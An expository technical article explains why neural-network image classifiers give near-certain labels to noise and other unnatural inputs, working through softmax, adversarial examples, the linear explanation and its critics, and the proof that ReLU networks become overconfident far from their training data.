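# Why trained classifiers give confident labels to noise and other unnatural inputs

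## What a classifier reports, and what "far from the training data" means

A classifier is a trained function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to each class in a fixed list. Many classifiers give one class a probability close to 1 even when the input belongs to none of them. In 2014, a network built to recognise everyday objects labelled a picture resembling television static as a motorcycle, with over 99% confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) describes many such pictures, made by a program that altered images step by step to raise the network's confidence. Newer networks have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) reports median confidence of 98% or more from two later designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on pictures that were almost entirely black.

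An unnatural input is one that people would not place in any of the classes. Noise is an example, and so is nonsense text. Much of the research uses three public collections of labelled images:

- MNIST: handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 grey pixels.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplanes, frogs, horses and trucks.
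- ImageNet: about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

A neural-network classifier first computes one raw score for each class, the logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one. Confidence is the largest of them.

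Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and a picture gets the logits 5, 3 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. The probabilities are therefore 86.7% for cat, 11.7% for dog and 1.6% for truck, and the confidence is 86.7%.

Subtracting 100 from every logit gives −95, −97 and −99 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is because dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(zₖ) gives pₖ = 1 / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − zₖ), which contains only the gaps between logits. Very low scores for all three classes might have indicated that the picture shows no cat, dog or truck, but softmax discards that information. High confidence also doesn't require large gaps. In the example, the top logit leads the others by 2 and 4. If it led by 6 and 12, confidence would be 99.75%.

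Because the probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, a three-class classifier can never report confidence below one third, and it reports exactly one third only when all three logits are equal. For K classes, this minimum, called uniform confidence, is 1/K, or 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered the ideal output for "rubbish class" examples, which are inputs that a person would place in no category. If each class had its own yes-or-no classifier, every one should give a probability near zero. Softmax probabilities can't all be near zero because they must sum to one, so the best available output is nearly uniform.

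### What the training loss measures

Training starts from examples with known labels. For each example, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the picture above really shows a cat, the loss is −ln(0.867), or about 0.14. If it shows a truck, the loss is about 4.14. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to bring down the average over all N examples:

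loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training input and yᵢ its label. The sum includes only training examples, so two networks could have identical losses but give completely different outputs for a picture of static, and the loss used in standard training would not favour either. On training examples, the loss does favour confidence, because it never quite reaches zero and wider gaps always lower it for a correctly labelled example. With gaps of 6 and 12, the loss on the cat picture falls to about 0.0025.

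It is useful for a classifier to be confident about some inputs far from its training examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a familiar object photographed from a new viewpoint. The photograph's pixels may differ greatly from those of every training image, but a good classifier should still label it. Any remedy for overconfidence has to preserve most of this ability.

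The loss also limits what confidence can mean. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty about which listed label is right from uncertainty about whether the input belongs with the training data. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane that shares the features separating cats from dogs, because its training never required it to learn what distinguishes either animal from an airplane.

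In their measurements, either kind of uncertainty could occur without the other. ImageNet photographs that fit several labels tended to get uncertain predictions, although they came from the training distribution. Li and colleagues also tested 14 ImageNet models with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of the pictures from outside the distribution.

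### Discriminative and generative models

The classifiers described so far are discriminative models. They learn p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x, and do not estimate how likely x itself is. A generative model also represents p(x), so it can in principle give the joint probability p(y, x) = p(y | x) p(x).

A discriminative model divides the whole input space among its classes, including regions that contain no training examples. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that this explains the confident labels they found. When inputs have thousands of dimensions, the region assigned to a class may be vastly larger than the part its training examples occupy, so a synthetic picture can lie deep inside that region without resembling any of them. They suggested that a generative model might help, because one could discount a confident label whenever p(x) was low. They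 could not test this because the generative models of the time did not handle ImageNet well enough. Later tests of generative models complicated the proposal, and interpreting those tests depends on what "far from the training data" means.

### Three meanings of "far"

The simplest meaning of "far" is numerical distance. A computer stores an MNIST image as 784 numbers, a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072, and an ImageNet photograph, at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels, as 150,528. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. An input is far away if it is a large distance from every training example. Researchers usually make such an input by multiplying an ordinary one by a large number.

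In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used "far" in this sense in their proof about a common type of network, and treated images separately because pixel values are bounded. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, two MNIST images can be at most √784 = 28 apart. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), confidence therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to 1 on such a bounded domain.

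"Far" can also mean improbable. The training distribution is the process that supplied the examples, such as people photographing objects and putting the pictures online. An input is far in this sense if that process almost never produces anything like it. Nobody can write down the true distribution of photographs, so researchers estimate it with generative models.

Finally, an input may be unrecognizable to a person. The term "unnatural input" refers to this sense, which depends on human judgement and has no formula.

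An input can be far from the training data in one sense and near in another. The pixel-by-pixel average of all the photographs in a collection is a greyish smear that nobody could identify, yet it is numerically closer to a typical photograph than typical photographs are to each other. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen photographs is exactly twice the average squared distance from a photograph to the smear. Conversely, multiplying every value in a picture of a dog by 1,000 moves it numerically far from any training image, but a viewing program that rescales brightness would display the same dog.

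An image can also look nearly blank without having unusual pixel values. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) started from a plain white image and changed about 0.3% of its values, on average, until OpenCLIP, a network that scores how well images match descriptions, matched it to a chosen class. The results look like white pages with a few coloured dots. Changing that many values moves an image by at most about 21 units of distance, while two images of that size can be up to 388 units apart.

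Probability is the hardest of the three to pin down. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood it gave to photographs of house numbers, in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 pictures needed 3.46 bits, the house numbers 2.39, and images of a single flat colour only 0.59. The house-number pictures have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and vary less around them, so their values fall within the CIFAR-10 data. Making pictures greyer raised their likelihood further.

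Diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, behave similarly. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found that blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood. Their method for finding high-likelihood pictures also produced cartoon-like drawings, although the models' training data contained no cartoons. Conversely, a recognisable photograph may be rated improbable. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) ranks ImageNet pictures by estimated probability, with single objects on plain backgrounds at the top and dense textures at the bottom.

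The puzzle arises partly because a point can have a high probability density while the region around it has little total probability. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 1,000 times, the most probable single sequence is all heads. That sequence will almost certainly never occur, because far more sequences have about 600 heads. A flat grey image may also have a high density and almost no chance of appearing. Li and colleagues accept that typicality, meaning closeness to what the process usually produces, matters more than density. They add that different definitions of typicality can give very different answers, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

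These differences limit what each kind of evidence can show. A theorem about inputs at ever larger distances does not by itself explain why a classifier confidently labels static, because every pixel in the static has an ordinary value.

### How unnatural inputs differ from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a natural input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier mislabel it. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term. They altered photographs in ways that were hard to see, and the network AlexNet then labelled each one an ostrich. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture whose altered version looks identical to the original and is numerically very close to it.

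The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half correctly.

When a classifier mislabels an adversarial image of a panda, it misses a correct label that was among its options. Static has no correct label among them, so the error is being confident in any of them. A network could therefore resist small changes to photographs and still give near-certain labels to noise. The two problems may share a cause, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, but they need separate tests.

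### Conservative boundaries

A classifier that rejected static would need class regions that stay close to the examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described such a region with a number game in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and reveals that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit all seven answers:

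| Rule | Numbers accepted | Simple? | Conservative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9 to the power 999 | Yes | No |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | Slightly less so | More so |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No | Yes |

A conservative boundary is a simple boundary that covers the known positive examples and as little else as possible. If it didn't have to be simple, the best boundary would be a bare list of the known examples, which rejects every other number. An image classifier built that way would recognise only its training photographs. The requirement to cover little else favours a narrower rule over "all odd numbers". Yudkowsky was interested in AI systems that pursue a learned concept as a goal, where an extreme case that technically fits the rule could do real damage.

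Methods that penalise false positives heavily may not find conservative boundaries by default. In the number game, the rule "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven labelled numbers, so no penalty on mistakes, however heavy, would change it. Someone in the discussion of the article pointed out that training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, so the simplest rule that fits the examples need not be the one the person had in mind. Cross-entropy training has the same problem because its loss includes no penalty for the amount of input space a class takes up.

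## Linear scores and confident answers to random noise

The simplest classifiers compute each logit as a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. With two classes, the gap between the logits determines the answer, and it is also a weighted sum:

gap = w · x + b

Here x is the input, w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. The expression w · x is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight. Softmax then gives the first class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). The boundary between the classes is where the gap is zero. In two dimensions this is a straight line, and in higher dimensions it is a flat surface called a hyperplane.

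### An open-ended region

As an input moves directly away from the boundary, the gap widens in proportion to the distance. Suppose it widens by 1 for every unit of distance:

| Distance from the boundary | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 6 | 6 | 99.75% |
| 9 | 9 | 99.99% |

If all the training examples lie within 3 units of the boundary, an input 9 units away gets higher confidence than any of them. Multiplying an input by a large number has the same effect. Doubling x doubles w · x but doesn't change b, so the gap roughly doubles. An input with w · x = 4 and b = −1 has a gap of 3, and doubling the input raises the gap to 7 and the confidence from 95.3% to 99.9%. Moving an input parallel to the boundary doesn't change the gap, so an input can also be any distance from the data and still get the same confidence. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017)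 uses a classifier that separates squares from circles to illustrate the problem. A point far beyond the circles, and unlike any of them, gets a confident "circle" label because it is far from the boundary.

A linear boundary also gives each class a large volume. Inputs made of 100 numbers between 0 and 1 fill a 100-dimensional cube, and a hyperplane through the centre puts half the cube on each side. A box that spans a quarter of each axis covers only 0.25¹⁰⁰ of the cube, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If all of a class's examples lie in that box, almost all of the space that gets the class's label is far from them.

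Points close to the hyperplane still get low confidence, but they make up a smaller share of the cube as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose half the weights are +1, half are −1, and b is zero. In 100 dimensions, about 30% of random points in the cube have a gap of more than 3 in either direction, and in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, about 71% do.

Deep networks are not linear, but measurements suggest that their confident regions are similarly spread out. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels, keeping every value in the valid range, until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class more than 90% confidence. They estimated that the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a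 class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the adjusted images and about 20 for photographs.

The larger estimate is high partly because its searches started from random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions. The experiment shows that a search can reach confident images from starting points all over the cube, but not that unadjusted noise gets 90% confidence.

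### The Gaussian noise experiment

Goodfellow and colleagues tested unadjusted noise in 2014. They disputed the belief that false labels for "rubbish class" inputs are hard to produce and mainly a problem of deep networks. They argued that if a classifier's scores are close to linear, any point far enough from the data should produce a false label.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a test on 10,000 noise images, with each of the 784 pixel values drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test gave these images to several classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5.

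| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate sigmoid outputs | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | No errors |

Each unit in a maxout network computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. The network's output is therefore piecewise linear, like that of a ReLU network, which combines linear steps with the function max(0, t).

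Sigmoid outputs give each digit its own yes-or-no probability, so an error requires at least one positive logit. If each logit had an independent 50% chance of being positive, 99.9% of the noise images would have caused an error. The actual rate of 68% suggests that the logits tended to be negative on noise, and softmax discards this kind of information.

Softmax regression has no hidden layers, only one weighted sum per class, so its errors show that the problem does not require depth. When scores are linear, larger weights widen the spread of the gap between two classes' scores on this noise. With 784 weights of size 0.05, the gap has a standard deviation of 1.4, and a gap of that size gives 80% confidence. With weights of size 0.2, the standard deviation is 5.6, and a gap of that size gives 99.6% confidence. However, the maxout network made many more errors than softmax regression, so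 a single layer of linear scores does not account for its full error rate. The RBF network, whose scores fade with distance from stored points, made no errors.

Goodfellow and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 noise images and a convolutional maxout network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. The network made errors on 93.4% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%.

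The false labels were unevenly distributed. On MNIST, 45.3% of the maxout network's errors were fives and none were eights. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were frogs and none were airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that two MNIST networks with different architectures never labelled noise as a 1. In the same study, the averages of the noise images that received each label did not resemble digits, but they helped to predict the class of real test digits. The labels given to noise therefore seem to depend partly on the patterns the networks use to recognise digits.

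Producing a particular label is harder than producing any label at all. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a method that takes a noise image x and makes one adjustment towards a chosen class i:

new image = x + ε ∇ₓ p(y = i | x)

The gradient ∇ₓ p(y = i | x) gives the rate at which the probability of class i changes with each pixel value, and ε sets the size of the step. If the first attempt fails, the method starts again with fresh noise. On CIFAR-10, a single attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten classes. Airplanes were the hardest, at 24.7%, or about four attempts per success. One step was always enough for frogs and trucks, even though the classifier had never labeled unadjusted noise as a truck.

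Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the long evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They also warned that their method might work less well with more classes, because a step towards one class could also raise another's score. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues found that searches starting from full-image noise could still reach high-confidence labels on ImageNet networks, most easily on ViT-B/16.

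### Noise with ordinary pixel values

Most of the values in the 2014 MNIST noise were impossible for an image, because about half were negative and another 16% were above the maximum of 1. The noise was also typically at least 28 away from any MNIST image, which is the largest possible distance between two valid images. For CIFAR-10, the researchers' preprocessing gave the photographs' values a standard deviation of about 0.5, half that of the noise.

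Noise can also stay within the valid range. *In or Out?* (2023) describes several standard kinds of noise for testing ImageNet classifiers. In uniform noise, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Another kind sets each value to 0 or 1, and a third shuffles the pixels of a real photograph. With a linear score, the gap varies only about 29% as widely under uniform noise as under the 2014 noise.

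In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported that an MNIST network averaged 91% confidence on Gaussian noise and 83% on uniform noise. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, both averaged 77% on Gaussian noise.

Even so, confidence was usually higher on real images than on noise. A randomly chosen test digit got higher confidence than a randomly chosen uniform noise image about 99% of the time. For Gaussian noise, the figure was 90% on MNIST, 97% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on CIFAR-100. A confidence of 83% may therefore be low for a particular network, but a user who took it as an 83% chance of being right would be badly misled.

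More recent networks give similar results, with one large exception. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the average confidence of networks with ordinary training on five image collections. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and the larger ResNet-18 for the others. They also tested "adversarial noise", which they made by searching near random inputs for inputs that gave the highest confidence.

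| Training images | Real test images | Uniform noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.5% | 27.2% | 95.1% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 97.0% | 85.8% | 99.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.4% | 75.4% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 74.8% | 86.5% |

LeNet's average confidence of 27% on uniform noise is far below the 83% that Hendrycks and Gimpel found with a fully connected MNIST network. Confidence on noise therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on the images it learned from. *On Mixup Training* (2019) supports this. On noise with the same mean and variance as the training images, an ordinary network was noticeably more confident than one trained on blends of pairs of images. LeNet's average was low, but a search for inputs it would label confidently still raised its confidence to 95%.

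Salvatore and colleagues' paper reports scores from CLIP, which, like OpenCLIP, compares images with descriptions. Real pictures typically scored about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scored about 0.25. Noise scored about 0.17 against long, specific descriptions.

### The linear explanation and its critics

Goodfellow and colleagues offered one explanation for both confident labels on noise and adversarial examples, which is that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a linear score if they all push it in the same direction. Suppose someone changes every pixel by a small amount ε, increasing pixels with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights. If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by εmn. With 784 weights of size 0.05 and changes of 0.1, it rises by about 3.9. Random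 changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the score by only 0.14.

They argued that deep networks are vulnerable too, because researchers design them to behave fairly linearly so that they are easier to train. When they changed an image of a digit steadily along an adversarial direction, the maxout network's logits followed nearly straight segments and became extreme as the image turned into rubbish. The wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of step sizes. Different classifiers also tended to make the same mistakes. When the maxout network and softmax regression both mislabelled an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

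Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the ordinary score w · x also grows with the number of pixels, so the change's effect relative to the score stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, giving them about 50 times as many dimensions. At both sizes, linear classifiers had the same error rate, and it took a change of about 0.16 per pixel to fool them on 99% of the digits.

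They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half. Switching an image's label required turning the right half from black to white, or the reverse, so the new label was correct.

Their alternative starts from the fact that natural images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction of little variation and pass very close to real images while changing few of their labels. In one of their examples, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels. They found that regularisation, a penalty that discourages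 large weights, limits this tilting.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation on deep networks, using a method that finds every point on the line between two inputs where a network switches from one linear formula to another. The line between an image and its adversarial version crossed many linear pieces, whereas both would lie on the same piece if the explanation were literally true. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, adversarial directions crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as random directions, although about a quarter of the images showed no excess.

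Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the slope at the original image with the slopes along the line, because crossing many pieces would matter little if their slopes were nearly the same. They found an average error of more than 250%. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples crossed up to five times fewer pieces than ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that vulnerable networks are too linear.

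Measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) partly support both sides. Boundaries near CIFAR-10 images curved more in adversarial directions than in random ones, and training against adversarial examples flattened them. But there were also up to 50 perpendicular directions around an image in which a boundary was close, and the distance to it grew only slowly from one direction to the next. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than scattered pockets.

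These criticisms mostly concern small changes to natural images, so much of the argument about noise still holds. Softmax regression is linear, and it made errors on 59.8% of the Gaussian noise. Boundary tilting gives another reason to expect confident labels on noise. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the tilted classifier relies mainly on the direction in which real data hardly vary. Noise that varies equally in every direction would get scores spread about six times as widely as the data's, and the training loss would not discourage this.

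A deep network's linearity near a photograph cannot establish how it behaves far away, because the path between them crosses many linear pieces. LeNet had 27% confidence on uniform noise, so high confidence is not inevitable within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks are almost always highly confident at much greater distances.

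## The proof that ReLU networks become certain far from their data

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying an input by ever larger numbers almost always makes the network's confidence approach 1, a behaviour called asymptotic overconfidence. The proof depends only on the kind of function a ReLU network computes, so it applies regardless of the training data or the network's accuracy on them.

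### A function with flat pieces

Consider a network with a single input x and two classes, A and B. Suppose the logit of A exceeds the logit of B by

gap(x) = 4·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

The network has two hidden units, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). A unit is on when its value is positive and off when it is zero. Below x = 0, both units are off and the gap is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the gap is 4x. Above 1, both are on and the gap is 4x − 3(x − 1), or x + 3. A graph of the gap therefore has three straight pieces, with slopes of 0, 4 and 1.

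Larger networks have the same structure. With one hidden layer, the logits are

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, ReLU has the same effect as multiplying by a matrix Σ, which has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. The formula then simplifies:

f(x) = W₂Σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Vx + a

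Here V = W₂ΣW₁ and a = W₂Σb₁ + b₂. A linear formula plus a constant is called affine, and a function with finitely many affine pieces is piecewise affine. Extra layers add factors to V but leave the form Vx + a unchanged. The form also stays the same with convolutional layers, connections that skip layers, and pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their average or maximum.

The inputs that share an on/off pattern make up a linear region. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is also convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Each unit's condition for being on or off is a linear inequality, which is satisfied by a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat surface. The region is the overlap of N such half-spaces, and an overlap of convex sets is convex.

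### The last region along a ray

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along the ray from zero through x. Hein and colleagues prove in Lemma 3.1 that for every x there is some α beyond which the ray stays in a single linear region.

To prove this, suppose that the ray changed regions infinitely many times. There are only finitely many regions, so it would eventually return to one it had left. But a convex region that contains two points of the ray also contains the segment between them, so the ray could not have left it. The ray therefore changes regions only finitely many times, and the last region it enters extends to infinity.

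Inside that last region, the logit of class k is

fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ is row k of V. Each logit now follows a straight line as α grows, with slope sₖ = vₖ · x. Let m be the class with the largest slope. In terms of the gaps between logits, its softmax probability is

pₘ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ exp(−α(sₘ − sₖ) − (aₘ − aₖ)))

where the sum runs over every class k other than m. All the differences sₘ − sₖ are positive, so every exponential shrinks towards zero as α grows, and pₘ tends to 1.

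Theorem 3.1 applies when V does not have two identical rows in any linear region. Then for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a scaling factor α such that the network gives some class a probability of at least 1 − ε on the input αx. That probability tends to 1 as α tends to infinity.

The constants aₖ can still matter at moderate distances. Suppose that, in the last region, the slopes for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1.5 and −1, and the constants are 0, 10 and 5:

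| α | Cat logit | Dog logit | Truck logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 25 | −5 | Dog, 99.3% |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | −15 | Cat and dog tie at 50% |
| 40 | 80 | 70 | −35 | Cat, 99.995% |

Confidence can therefore fall before it rises, and a test that stops at α = 20 would miss the final result. The theorem doesn't give a value for how large α has to be. With ten classes, a logit that exceeds each of the others by 9.1 guarantees 99.9% confidence. If the steepest slope exceeds the next by 0.01, reaching that lead takes an α of about 910, ignoring the constant terms.

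By the same argument, a ray that starts at any point, such as a training example, and goes in any direction must also end up in a single region. The predicted class far along the ray depends on the slopes in that direction, and the input need not resemble any of that class's examples.

### When the conditions fail

If two classes have identical rows in the last region, the gap between them stays constant there. This prevents certainty only if the two classes share the steepest slope. In the one-input network, for example, both units are off below x = 0, so both classes have a slope of zero and confidence stays at 50% no matter how far left x moves.

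Hein and colleagues considered identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output was constant anyway. The rows would be identical if every unit in the network's first layer were off, but this is very unlikely when the layer is large. If each of 100 units had an independent 50% chance of being off far out in a random direction, all of them would be off in about one direction in 10³⁰. Identical rows in one region would also help only the inputs in that region, so a network would need them in every region that extends to infinity to avoid asymptotic overconfidence altogether. Hein and colleagues knew of no way to enforce this in training.

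The theorem holds for "almost every" direction because two classes with different rows can still tie for the steepest slope in particular directions. With two classes and linear scores, these are the directions parallel to the boundary, where the gap between the scores stays constant. In two dimensions, only two directions are parallel to the boundary, so a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of them. In directions close to these, the network still becomes certain, but only at a greater distance.

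*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a version of the theorem in which only one of the input's numbers grows. It requires V to have no zero entries in the last region, and the growing number to have a different weight for each class. In one of the paper's two-dimensional examples, only about 6.3% of the plotted points lay where V had a zero entry. This version is relevant to medical records and other tables of measurements, where a single value can be very wrong. For example, a body weight entered in grams instead of kilograms is 1,000 times too large.

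### Two networks that fit the same data

The theorem guarantees that some class will win, but the training data may not determine which one. Suppose every training example of the one-input problem has x between 0 and 1. Changing the weight on the second unit from −3 to −5 gives another network:

gap(x) = 4·ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 1)

The second unit is off up to x = 1, so the two networks have identical outputs and losses. Above 1, the new gap is 5 − x, which reaches zero at x = 5. Beyond that, B has the higher score.

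| x | Gap with weight −3 | Answer | Gap with weight −5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | A, 88.1% | 2 | A, 88.1% |
| 1 | 4 | A, 98.2% | 4 | A, 98.2% |
| 5 | 8 | A, 99.97% | 0 | 50% each |
| 10 | 13 | A, 99.9998% | −5 | B, 99.3% |

At x = 10 both networks are nearly certain, but they disagree. With a weight of −4, the gap would stay at 4 for every x above 1, and the network would remain 98.2% confident in A. That network has the same slope for both classes in its last region, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it still gives a confident answer far from the data, with no data to support it.

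Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss. The second unit is off for every training example, so its weight has no effect on the loss and would keep the random value it had before training. But many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. This would push the second unit's weight towards zero and leave a gap of 4x, or 40 at x = 10.

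In a realistic network, most units are on for at least some training examples, so fitting the data also partly determines the slopes far away. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained small ReLU networks to predict a number from a single input. Beyond the training range, the networks typically continued the trend they had at its edge.

Continuing a trend is sometimes correct. If class A means "warmer than freezing" and x is a temperature, a classifier should become more certain of A as x rises. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about networks that predict numbers. A ReLU network can learn |x| from a limited range and remain accurate far outside it, because |x| consists of two straight pieces. If it learns x² between −3 and 3, it continues past 3 along a line close to 6x − 9, which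 gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The network extends straight lines in both cases, and its output doesn't show whether this was justified.

A method that kept track of its evidence would behave differently. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, discuss an estimate from Bayesian statistics for a problem with two classes. If s of the N examples observed so far belong to class A, the estimated probability of A is

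(s + c) / (N + 2c)

where c sets the strength of the initial assumption that the classes are equally likely. With c = 1, the estimate is one half before any examples and two thirds after a single example of A. With c close to 0, one example is enough for near certainty. A ReLU network has no equivalent of N for the neighbourhood of an input. Its confidence at x = 10 depends on slopes, even though no example lies anywhere near.

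Grefsrud and colleagues also tested six methods on three synthetic datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, meaning their probabilities roughly matched the actual frequencies. But none of the four methods based on neural networks consistently reported more uncertainty where data were lacking. Good calibration on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier behaves elsewhere.

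### Why adjusting the output does not help

Temperature scaling is a common remedy for overconfidence. It divides every logit by a fixed number T before applying softmax, which also divides every gap by T. In the first one-input network, setting T to 10 reduces the gap at x = 10 from 13 to 1.3, and confidence falls to 78.6%. But the gap at x = 100 is 103, and dividing it by 10 still leaves 99.997% confidence. No fixed T can keep confidence low far from the data, because the gap grows without limit. Setting T to 10 also reduces confidence at x = 1, where there is training data, from 98.2% to 59.9%.

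A reject option makes a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. This fails because confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 100% as inputs get farther from the data. In the example, every threshold that accepts x = 1 also accepts x = 10. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture can remove the problem. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) proves that one such architecture becomes less confident far from the data.

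Cruder checks would catch inputs that are numerically far from the training data. Very large gaps between logits require very large logits, so a program could flag logits far outside the range seen in training. For images, it could instead check that every pixel value is valid. These checks would miss unnatural inputs with ordinary values.

Another approach is to train several networks and compare their answers. Averaging the two one-input networks at x = 10 gives A a probability of about 50%, which correctly suggests that the label is unknown. This works only because the two networks happen to disagree. Ulmer and Cinà proved that, under their conditions, four common measures of uncertainty for such groups approach fixed values as one number in the input grows. The measures include the entropy of the averaged prediction and the variance between the networks' answers. Each fixed value may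 be high or low, depending on how much the networks disagree. The result also covers Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off.

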